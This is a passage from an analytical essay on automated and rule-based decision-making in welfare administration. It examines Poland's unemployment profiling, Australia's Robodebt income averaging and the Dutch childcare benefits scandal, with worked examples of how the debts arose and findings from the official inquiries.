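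This suggests a limit to statistical tests of fairness. A test can show whether a model is equally accurate for women and men, but not whether its designers chose the right thing to predict. If they chose wrongly, even perfect accuracy will not correct the mistake.

### How designers explain their part

Interview studies give some idea of how the people who build these systems see their own responsibility. In a 2020 study, Orr and Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, who accepted some responsibility for the effects of their work but assigned much of it to others. They said that employers, clients and lawmakers set the terms, that users decided what to do with the product, and that the systems could develop in ways their makers did not control. In a 2023 study, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. Many built components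 that others would combine into a product, and thought questions about possible harm were the job of someone earlier or later in the chain.

These studies cover small groups of volunteers, most of whom did not work on government decisions, and record what they said rather than what they did. It would also be unfair to treat every such answer as an excuse, because an engineer who builds a general tool for recognising text may not know that a welfare office will use it. But each person's account can be true while nobody examines the system as a whole.

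Developers inside government seem to worry more about how officials will use their work. In 2018, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns published interviews with 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries, in areas such as taxation, policing and child protection. Many were already thinking about fairness, and about colleagues who might trust a prediction too much or ignore it, but they lacked the time and authority to act on these concerns. They also had to deal with changing data, sceptical managers and limited budgets, and found that academic research on fair algorithms offered little help with these problems.

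A dispute in Arkansas shows what can happen when neither the designer nor the agency is clearly responsible for a system. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care the state would pay for. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted disabled and elderly people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours. The technology site The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers who challenged the system also found errors in the software. It mishandled cerebral palsy and produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom were given too few hours.

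Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led the design of the algorithm, told The Verge that there was no best practice for telling people how such a system worked. He agreed that his group should probably find a way to do this, but compared it to dusting under his bed. He later clarified that he thought the job belonged to those who put the system into use. That division of labour is defensible if the agency understands the algorithm well enough to explain it. In Arkansas, it left patients to find the mistakes, which came to light only when a legal aid group went to court. In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the system because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. As in Poland, the challengers won because of how the state had made the rule, so the judge did not have to decide how many hours of care a person needed.

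### Numbers as protection

A government might turn to a formula because it wants better decisions, or because its critics do not trust its officials to make them. The historian Theodore Porter examined the second motive in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), where he described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials with this motive pursue what he called "mechanical objectivity", following fixed rules so that their personal judgement appears to play no part.

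Porter argued that officials rely on such rules most when their own position is weak. In the nineteenth century, French state engineers had high status and could combine their calculations with expert judgement. British actuaries of the same period told a parliamentary committee that nobody could assess an insurance company by formula alone. The US Army Corps of Engineers had more powerful opponents. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies disputed its plans for dams and waterways, so it developed increasingly strict rules for calculating costs and benefits. Its engineers could then cite these calculations when a politician asked why his district had not got a dam.

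Much of this fits Poland. The ministry had little authority over the local offices, and critics accused their staff of making arbitrary decisions and favouring people who were easy to place in jobs. The ministry also suspected that many unemployed people registered only to get health insurance. A formula seemed to offer a way to control the offices, their staff and the unemployed, and the ministry later claimed that it had greatly reduced the variation in clerks' decisions.

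But the American engineers' opponents could dispute their figures, which forced the engineers to make their methods more consistent. The Polish ministry hid its points and cut-offs and could change them without telling anyone, so it appeared to follow a rule without being constrained by a public one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the scientific language around profiling as a "smokescreen" for a change in social rights. The word is a fair description of the effect, but it implies more deliberate deception than the evidence shows for every member of the team, some of whom seem to have believed that the questionnaire identified people who didn't want to work.

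### In defence of formal rules

Discretion can hide choices even better than a formula. Before 2014, a Polish clerk who thought a woman of 52 was not worth training could leave her off the list, and no document would record why. The points were crude and sometimes unfair, but they were written down. Once Panoptykon had published them, anyone could see that the system deducted one point for being a woman, and auditors could criticise it as discriminatory. Nobody could have complained so precisely about the private opinions of clerks in almost 350 offices.

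Since the 1980s, supporters of turning law into code have argued, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur explain, that a formal version of a law would remove ambiguity and record how its authors resolved each doubtful point. One method these supporters propose is to link every part of the program to the legal provision it carries out, so that a change in the law shows which code to change. In Poland, this method would have exposed the problem at once, because there was no legal provision to link to the cut-off of 59 points or the target of 20–60–20.

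The argument is sound, but it supports only published rules. The Polish formula was in use for about two years before a court ordered the ministry to deal with the foundation's request for it, and the foundation had lawyers and a leaked copy of the staff manual. A secret rule may be easier to apply consistently than a clerk's judgement, but it is no easier to challenge, and it can repeat one mistake in every office in the country. Niklas therefore argues that courts, regulators or a special parliamentary committee should supervise the translation of law into code.

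### Who made the decisions?

Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to give power to system-level bureaucrats such as programmers, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that ministry officials in Poland had made most of the important choices. The officials formed a team with managers and front-line staff from eight employment offices, and the team wrote the questions and agreed on the first set of points through discussion. A statistician joined later, with instructions to improve the scales and reach the proportions the ministry wanted.

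The evidence for this is good. The researchers had dated documents as well as interviews, so they did not have to rely on participants who might prefer to blame someone else, and the ministry's own report states the target. But the account may slightly understate the role of statistics. The repeated changes to raise Cronbach's alpha altered the points for many answers, and points could decide a person's profile. Whoever made those changes therefore had influence over individual cases, even if the ministry had already fixed the approximate size of each group.

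Poland is also a case where political control was more likely to be found. The ministry built the points system itself, and it was simple enough for a civil servant with no training in statistics to understand every part. With a statistical model like Rotterdam's, officials would have found it much harder to foresee how a technical choice would affect particular people. In such systems, analysts may well make decisions that no minister knows about. The Polish finding therefore does not refute the idea of the system-level bureaucrat, but shows that it can understate ministers' responsibility.

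Better ethical training for programmers would have done little to remedy the problem in Warsaw, because the statistician was told what the proportions had to be. Members of parliament could have asked the minister how many people the formula would put in profile III and who had chosen that number. They could have understood the answer without reading any code, but to ask the question they first had to know that someone had chosen the number.

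## How did income averaging become a debt in Australia?

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler arithmetic than the Polish formula. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked them to explain the difference and could then demand repayment. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the public inquiry into the scheme. She concluded in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

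### Dividing by 26

Australian law assessed benefits one fortnight at a time, so a person could earn a good wage for half the year and lawfully claim benefits for the other half. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$26,000. The job then ends, and the person claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

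To turn this into a debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be due only A$100. The claimant received A$550, so averaging shows an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the half-year. The true debt is zero. If *b*(*x*) is the benefit due on a fortnightly income of *x*, *r* is the income reported for a fortnight and *Y* is the annual income, then

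alleged debt = sum of [*b*(*r*) − *b*(*Y*/26)] over the fortnights on benefits.

A correct calculation would replace *Y*/26 with what the person earned in that fortnight. An annual total doesn't contain this information. An example is three people with the same tax record, who each claim for half the year and report no income while claiming.

| How the person earned A$26,000 | True debt | Debt by averaging |
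|---|---|---|
| All of it in the half-year before claiming | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| A$1,000 every fortnight, all year | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| All of it while claiming | A$7,150 | A$5,850 |

Averaging produces the same debt for an honest person as for one who hid A$1,000 a fortnight, and too small a debt for the person who hid the most. Only payslips or bank statements could distinguish these cases. Averaging over only the months worked would have spared the honest person, but not a casual worker whose shifts changed every week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that students were especially unlikely to fit the assumption of steady earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

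The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's report, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The percentage doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have ruled out treating the average as reliable.

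### From occasional method to default

Averaging can be reasonable when someone confirms that their income was regular. Before Robodebt, officials rarely used it, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average was realistic. The law also allowed it in a few specific circumstances.

The new scheme reversed this order. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, explains that the software compared the average with the reported income. The department then invited the recipient to disprove the apparent under-reporting, and demanded repayment if they did not. No official first had to establish that the person had earned the money in the fortnight concerned. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Commission's finding that debts based on incorrect data "were issued with no review".

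This change transferred most of the work to recipients. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people contacted in 2016 might need payslips more than five years old. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond, far more than the department had assumed in its budget proposal. Someone might have moved house or not understood the letter, but under the process, not responding counted as failing to disprove the debt.

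Automation let the department do this on a huge scale. Information Age reports that the department aimed to make as many interventions in a week as it usually made in a year. In the weeks before Christmas 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

But the change of rule mattered even without full automation. Staff began a manual version in July 2015, a year before the online system started, and it greatly increased the use of averaging. After heavy public criticism, the government required a manual step from February 2017 before anyone calculated a debt by averaging. Staff still did not need proof of fortnightly income, and averaging contributed to between 52 and 66 percent of debts in the following years.

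### "No change"

Officials removed the word "averaging" from the proposal while preparing it for ministers. In January 2015, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then changed the draft brief so that it no longer mentioned "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning", or the need to change the law. The brief that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed in February did mention legislative change, but it didn't clearly explain the reason for it.

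In March, the proposal went to the cabinet committee that approves spending, with an assurance that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". This was false, because the department intended to make averaging, until then an occasional method, its normal response when recipients supplied no evidence. The earlier use of averaging helped officials present the scheme as a faster way of doing familiar work.

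They later defended averaging as a "last resort". Under Robodebt, this usually meant that the recipient had not supplied evidence of their earnings, not that the agency had exhausted other ways of finding out. Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, praised the system as a "great example of the Government using technology" to improve compliance. In January 2017, Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, told staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts.

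Human Services also denied that its letters had an error rate. It had announced that about 80 percent of those sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, and critics described the rest as a 20 percent error rate. The 80 percent could include debts that the department had calculated by averaging because the recipient hadn't replied, so neither figure measured how often people actually owed a debt.

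### Legal warnings and staff complaints

The first legal warning came before the scheme reached Cabinet. PM&C's summary gives the following sequence.

| Date | Advice or ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that debts based on "annual smoothing" may not comply with the law | Human Services continues to develop the plan |
| January 2015 | A Social Services official strongly advises against it | Withnell removes the references to averaging |
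| January 2017 | A Social Services lawyer advises that averaging is acceptable as a last resort | The department uses this advice to reassure the Ombudsman |
| March 2017 | A tribunal finds that averaging is insufficient evidence for a debt | Human Services neither appeals nor stops |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sends Social Services draft advice that casts doubt on the scheme | Social Services pays for the advice but never has it finalised |
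| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that a recipient's court challenge has good prospects | Human Services takes five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that the use of averaging is unlawful | The government stops relying solely on averages in November |

The Commission found that the favourable advice of January 2017 was wrong and that a colleague's pressure had influenced the lawyer who wrote it. It also found that Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. When the department handed it over, officials falsely said that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet their concerns.

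Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme complied with the law. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked what advice his department held. The Ombudsman gave Pratt's assurance substantial weight in a report that April, and both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. The report was less independent than it appeared, because much of the Ombudsman's confidence came from the department under investigation. A new minister later received a briefing that the legal basis was "sound".

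Colleen Taylor, a front-line compliance officer, saw that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then her director. She emailed Campbell in January 2017, but the Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubts about the scheme's legality from early 2017. Her superiors refused her request for outside advice, but another manager eventually agreed to obtain the Clayton Utz opinion.

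The Commission recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when designing programmes and give them better ways to report problems. In *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, Neilson (2026) reports that a staff member at the agency, now called Services Australia, more recently alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

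### Debts, distress and deaths

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or about A$4,000 each. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a total of more than 500,000 victims, which may include people the department investigated without raising a debt.

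Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She had just finished maternity leave and could not afford medical care for her daughter. Other recipients described long periods of anxiety and said they felt the government was treating them as criminals. Counting only the money wrongly collected would miss much of this harm, including the distress of people who managed to prove they owed nothing.

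The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. It identified another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter about a discrepancy. Holmes was confident that there were other such deaths, but Services Australia could not supply a total, and she accepted that reliable figures would be difficult to gather. The evidence supports a finding that the scheme contributed to deaths, but it is not enough to estimate how many.

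The department's protections for vulnerable people depended partly on indicators in their records. In September 2015, it learned that one man, who later died, had depression and had reported thinking about suicide. The Commission concluded that his record should have had an indicator. By July 2017, Tudge knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had said the scheme was a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

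### Deference, framing and deceit

Some observers have attributed the scheme's persistence partly to automation bias. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that many people recognised the scheme's flaws but failed to challenge the results, and suggests that a dislike of uncertainty contributed. That might be true of some staff who processed averaged debts after 2017. Taylor's complaints show that at least one officer looked beyond the output, but they don't show how the thousands of other staff behaved.

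Automation bias is a poor explanation for what senior officials did. They understood the method they were relying on, and some had received advice that it was unlawful. Christian Porter, acting human services minister in early 2017, knew that the scheme used averaging. The Commission remarked that it "did not take a genius" to see that averages would often be wrong for people with irregular incomes. The original online system also did not require an official to approve each debt, so there was often nobody to defer to the computer.

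Technical framing explains more than automation bias does, especially in the early stages. Two Human Services officials, Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, thought that averaging satisfied the requirement to assess fortnightly income because dividing an annual figure by 26 produced a fortnightly amount. They mistook this average for evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The Commission found no evidence that they knew in 2014 that the method was unlawful, and could not conclude that they later meant to mislead Cabinet.

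The framing also affected people who knew less about the plan. Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, read the assurance that the department would not change how it calculated overpayments. The Commission decided she was entitled to accept it. She could be misled without trusting a computer, because officials had described a new policy as an administrative improvement.

Other findings are harder to attribute to either idea because they concern deceit, silence and a failure to ask questions, which can occur without computers. The Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had knowingly misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading but stayed silent because Morrison wanted the plan and the savings depended on averaging. It found that Morrison had allowed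 Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position seemed to have changed.

The public defence of Robodebt was also often openly political. Morrison promised to be a "welfare cop", and Tudge talked of "cracking down" on people who broke the rules. Ministers blurred the difference between fraud, which the Commission found to be minuscule, and accidental overpayments. In doing so they blamed recipients, whereas technical framing would make the debts look like neutral calculations. Officials used both, with ministers giving a moral reason to pursue people and the department insisting that its method had not changed.

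Pressure for savings best explains why people who knew about the problems let the scheme continue. The Commission described public servants anxious to please ministers and reluctant to deliver bad news. Technical framing helped them get the plan past people who might have objected, and automation let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of recipients. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

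Honesty about the legal advice might not have prevented inaccurate debts, because Cabinet could have asked parliament to make averaging lawful. But ministers would then have had to defend in public a rule that charged people for income they might not have earned.

### Compensation, corruption findings and new rules

The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025 it agreed, subject to the Federal Court's approval, to pay a further A$475 million to settle claims that drew on evidence from the Royal Commission.

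Holmes had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC initially declined to investigate, as Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"* recounts, but opened an investigation in April 2025. On 11 March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

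The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and that criminal courts could not use key admissions from its investigation. Its findings of corruption required proof only on the balance of probabilities.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argues that the NACC's findings clear him of misleading Cabinet and support his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The Royal Commission had rejected that evidence as untrue. The NACC evidently disagreed with the Royal Commission about Morrison, and attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. But even if averaging was an old practice, that would not show that using it as the sole basis for debts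 was old or lawful. An official can also show poor judgment without being corrupt.

Reform of automated decision-making has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework with clear routes to review, plain explanations, and published business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decision systems. The government accepted both in November 2023, according to UTS (2023), but The New Daily (2026) complained in an April opinion piece that nothing had changed. A narrower change, to the Privacy Act, is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. It will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with software.

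Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against averaging while serving on the tribunal, assesses the wider reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He thinks they protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm.

Publishing the algorithm would probably have achieved less in Australia than it did in Poland. By early 2017 the public knew that the department was averaging people's incomes, and the scheme still lasted almost three more years. The legal advice was better hidden, so the Royal Commission recommended that officials attach any advice about the need for new legislation when they send ministers a spending proposal. According to NACC, the government has now carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

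## How did risk selection and strict rules combine in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Like Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal left people with debts far out of proportion to anything they had done wrong, but no single formula produced those debts. The tax authority's benefits office reclaimed whole years of benefit over small errors. Fraud teams stopped payments to groups of parents before investigating them individually. From 2013 the office also used a risk model to choose applications for manual checks. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

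Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented Injustice") gives the fullest account of the repayment rule and the fraud teams. It is the report of a committee of the Dutch lower house that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath, but whose remit excluded risk profiles and blacklists. The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). Someone who reads only one of these reports could easily blame the model for everything or overlook it.

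### One error and a year's benefit

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), low-income households could get up to 96 percent of their costs and high-income households about a third. Parents pay the rest. The state pays its share in advance and settles the exact amount later.

In 2004, nine years before the benefits office had a risk model, the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, and Parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause. According to the committee's summary, the cabinet argued that the office had so many benefits to pay that it needed to work like a machine, and that exceptions would put sand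 in the gears. This argument comes close to technical framing, because the cabinet treated a choice about mercy as a requirement of efficient processing.

If parents had not paid their full share, or a signature was missing, the office reclaimed the benefit for the entire year, although the parents had usually spent the money on childcare. The office itself adopted this "all-or-nothing" approach to small errors, which was not written in the law.

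Suppose childcare costs *C* a year, the state pays a share *r* of that, and the parents leave an amount *u* unpaid. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parents must repay the whole benefit, *rC*. If the office instead calculates the benefit from the costs they paid, they must repay *ru*. For example, two hypothetical families each have costs of €12,000 and leave €500 unpaid.

| Family | Benefit received | Repayment, all or nothing | Repayment, proportional |
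|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, state pays 90% | €10,800 | €10,800 | €450 |
| High income, state pays a third | €4,000 | €4,000 | €167 |

The poorer family has to repay far more for the same mistake because it needed more help in the first place.

### Ten years of favourable rulings

In 2009 the office asked the state attorney, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could reclaim everything from parents who had not paid their share. He advised that it could reduce the benefit and award part of the money, and that it should assess each case individually. He called the strict approach only "arguable", but the office chose that approach because it regarded these parents as fraudsters.

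The Council of State did not object in the cases it heard. The office took the rulings as permission to continue, and extended the approach to administrative errors. The rulings also made the approach harder to change. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted to reclaim only the unpaid share from one group of parents. After a Council ruling that December, his officials told him that the law required full repayment, and he gave way. Two years later, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid share in such cases, but officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to change the rule.

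Robodebt's managers also had legal advice against their method, but the Dutch office had years of support from the highest court. Its officials therefore had some basis for saying that the law left them no choice. Yet the office had asked the courts to approve that reading of the law after its own lawyer had described a more lenient one. The Council abandoned the all-or-nothing approach on 23 October 2019, and the government introduced proportional repayment that December. The committee concluded that the administrative courts had for years helped sustain a harsh practice that the law did not require.

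### Fraud teams without the model

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. The case did not involve childcare, but it increased the pressure on the whole benefits office. The finance ministry gave the office €25 million for extra checks and required it to earn that back every year by reducing unjustified payments. Managers worked to that target until 2019. Amnesty calls the target a perverse incentive to seize money whether or not an accusation was correct. Clearing an honest parent did not help meet the target, though this doesn't prove that anyone made a false accusation on purpose.

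That summer the tax authority set up a team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, or CAF, to catch people who organised fraud, such as the owner of a dishonest childminding agency. But investigating an agency could put all its customers under suspicion. Staff stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, sometimes in the middle of the year, before looking into individual cases. They then checked each parent's paperwork extremely strictly.

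Senior tax officials knew that this could harm innocent people. In 2015 they recorded a "dilemma" about an approach that was "80% wrong/20% right", meaning that perhaps a fifth of the parents had done nothing wrong. They had no data to support the ratio. In the CAF 11 case, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. Even by the officials' own guess, about 46 of those families would have been innocent. Investigators concluded that the childcare organisation in that case had not committed fraud, but the office still pursued the parents.

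Staff also searched for suspects by nationality. In one case, tax officials found 120 to 150 tax returns with false gift deductions and traced them to an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They suspected someone was taking advantage of Ghanaians. In January 2014, the benefits office responded by retrieving data on all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit. Even if every one of those returns had come from a dishonest childcare claimant, they would have made up at most 2.5 percent of the group. An internal analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The office said it took no further action against Ghanaian applicants, but the regulator could not confirm this.

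The next month, staff ran a similar manual database search by nationality, this time for Bulgarian applicants, after investigators noticed renewed activity under two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case. They found 363 people, judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters.

### What the model did, and what reviewers knew

The risk model compared each new or changed application with earlier ones that the office considered correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare provider, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Each month, staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office said that staff in principle checked every application above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below that. Most other applications went through automatically.

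Until 2011, inadequate software forced the office to check applications only after payment, sometimes five years later. The stated purpose of risk selection was reasonable, since catching an error early could save a parent from a large repayment.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being a citizen raised the score, but not enough to select an application without other indicators. The regulator found records of this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The office removed it after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

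Citizenship is somewhat relevant to the benefit, because foreigners need a right to live in the Netherlands to claim it. But the model did not check for that right, so it also raised the scores of foreigners who were entitled to the benefit. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that this was unlawful discrimination. The model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch, but the office kept their second nationality on file without needing it. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

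Reviewers did not know why the system had selected a file. They could read the application, call the parent or ask for documents, and if everything was in order they released the payment along with any arrears. They could check whether an application was correct, but not whether its selection had been fair. Without figures on how often reviewers cleared files, nobody can say whether automation bias affected their decisions.

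Even a perfect reviewer could have corrected only some of the harm.

| Problem | Source | What a reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| A correct application has a high score | Risk model | Approve it and release the money |
| Foreigners have a higher chance of selection | Citizenship indicator | Nothing, because the reasons for selection were hidden |
| A whole group loses its payments | Fraud team | Clear individual parents, but only after the payments had stopped |
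| A €500 shortfall leads to a €10,800 demand | Repayment rule | Check that the shortfall is real, but not reduce the demand |

Explaining the scores to reviewers might have exposed the citizenship indicator sooner. It would not have given them any power over the repayment rule.

### "Fraud" and "gross negligence"

The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, not the risk that a parent was lying. Policy documents often blurred the two. In late 2013 the social affairs ministry planned to force bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefits of parents with faulty paperwork. The proposal called them "fraudulent parents". It also noted that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets, so the label applied to most of these parents.

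The label "intent or gross negligence" harmed parents more directly, because it denied them an affordable payment plan. Parents who owed money could normally ask for one. After two years the office stopped collecting what remained, although it could deduct the debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. Parents with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which meant €450 a month for the poorer family in the example. If that family could afford only €50 a month, it would have paid €1,200 over the same two years under a personal plan. Parents who missed payments could lose their car or be forced to sell their home.

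Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan because of this label, often without a second assessor. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late. In February 2016 an internal memo proposed giving the label, without any check, to everyone who had to repay more than €3,000, so that the office could quickly process 7,000 requests. Amnesty International describes this as the office's practice, but the parliamentary committee had not established whether anyone carried out the proposal. A 2019 briefing to the junior finance minister mentions a threshold amount for the label, so the office evidently used some such rule.

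Such a rule treats the size of a debt as evidence of guilt. Under the all-or-nothing approach, an honest parent could owe more than €3,000 because of one missing signature. The debt would then justify the label, which would make the debt impossible to pay, and none of these steps needed a self-learning model.

Debt counselling services could also refuse to help accused parents, and other authorities could treat them as deliberate fraudsters. The tax authority separately kept a blacklist of potential fraudsters that included some of the parents. The regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for the blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Press reports also linked being on the blacklist to a higher score in the childcare risk model. If those reports are right, one official's suspicion could reach another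 official as a higher risk score from the model.

From 2012 to 2019, the office gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people, mostly over childcare benefit. The government later reviewed a sample and judged the label unjustified by current standards in 94 percent of cases. Some of these were cases in which officials had failed to record or explain their reasons, so fewer than 94 percent of the people may have acted in good faith. Still, the review showed that the office could seldom justify a label it had used for years to refuse payment plans.

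### How much did the algorithm matter?

Campaigners and officials have sometimes made the model sound like the main cause. Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) states that the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of people as a result of the algorithm. But the report it announces calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination.

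The timing is also evidence against the broader claim. The office adopted the all-or-nothing approach and pursued groups of parents before it had the model. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children who received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012, a year before the model came into use.

The model also selected a limited number of files for review. If staff reviewed 100 high-scoring files a month, they would have reviewed 7,200 over six years, and some of those applications must have been correct. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The number of files could be higher if staff checked every score above 0.8, but the model would have had to select many more than 7,200 to account for most of the victims.

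The tax authority also says the fraud teams did not use the model to choose cases, although they sometimes looked up scores for parents already under suspicion. This claim deserves some caution, because in 2017 the authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks, and had to correct that answer two years later. But the documents the regulator collected do describe investigations that began with tips from health inspectors, police and other officials.

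The repayment rule seems to explain most of the financial ruin among parents who had made a mistake. Removing the citizenship indicator would have made selection fairer, but a selected parent with a €500 shortfall would still have faced a demand for €10,800. With proportional repayment, the same parent would have owed €450, however the file had been selected. The model and the fraud teams matter more in explaining which parents faced the rule. Discrimination in that selection was wrong even when the parent ended up owing nothing.

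Amnesty and the regulator also disagree about what to call the discrimination. The regulator found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, was blunter in public, calling "the whole system" discriminatory, Associated Press (2020) reported. Amnesty calls the model's use of citizenship racial profiling. It argues that nationality is often part of ethnicity and that the indicator reflected a belief that foreigners were more likely to cheat. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence is weak, since an applicant's score depended partly on whether they were Dutch.

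### Families, debts and children in care

Nobody knows exactly how many families the office harmed. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, but officials had not yet assessed all their claims, and other victims had not come forward. Uijlenbroek (2020), a former head of the tax authority, wrote in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that the debts sometimes ran to tens of thousands of euros and pushed families into poverty. Leysner was told to repay even more, and she described nine years of stress, depression and a separation from her children's father.

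In October 2021 Statistics Netherlands reported that the authorities had taken 1,115 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020. Later counts were higher, partly because the government had recognised more parents as victims. These figures do not show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal. In 2022 the statistics office compared the victims with similar families and found no sign that the scandal had made child-protection orders more likely for the group as a whole. This result does not rule out that debt led some families to lose a child.

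### The 2024 inquiry and compensation

A second parliamentary committee looked at fraud policy and public services more widely, and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024. It concluded that another benefits scandal could happen tomorrow. Stultiens (2024) reminded the prime minister of this conclusion that October in *Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President*. The cabinet in office when the report was published left the full response to its successor, which replied in December (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024). The use of risk profiles was still in dispute in May 2026, when a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*).

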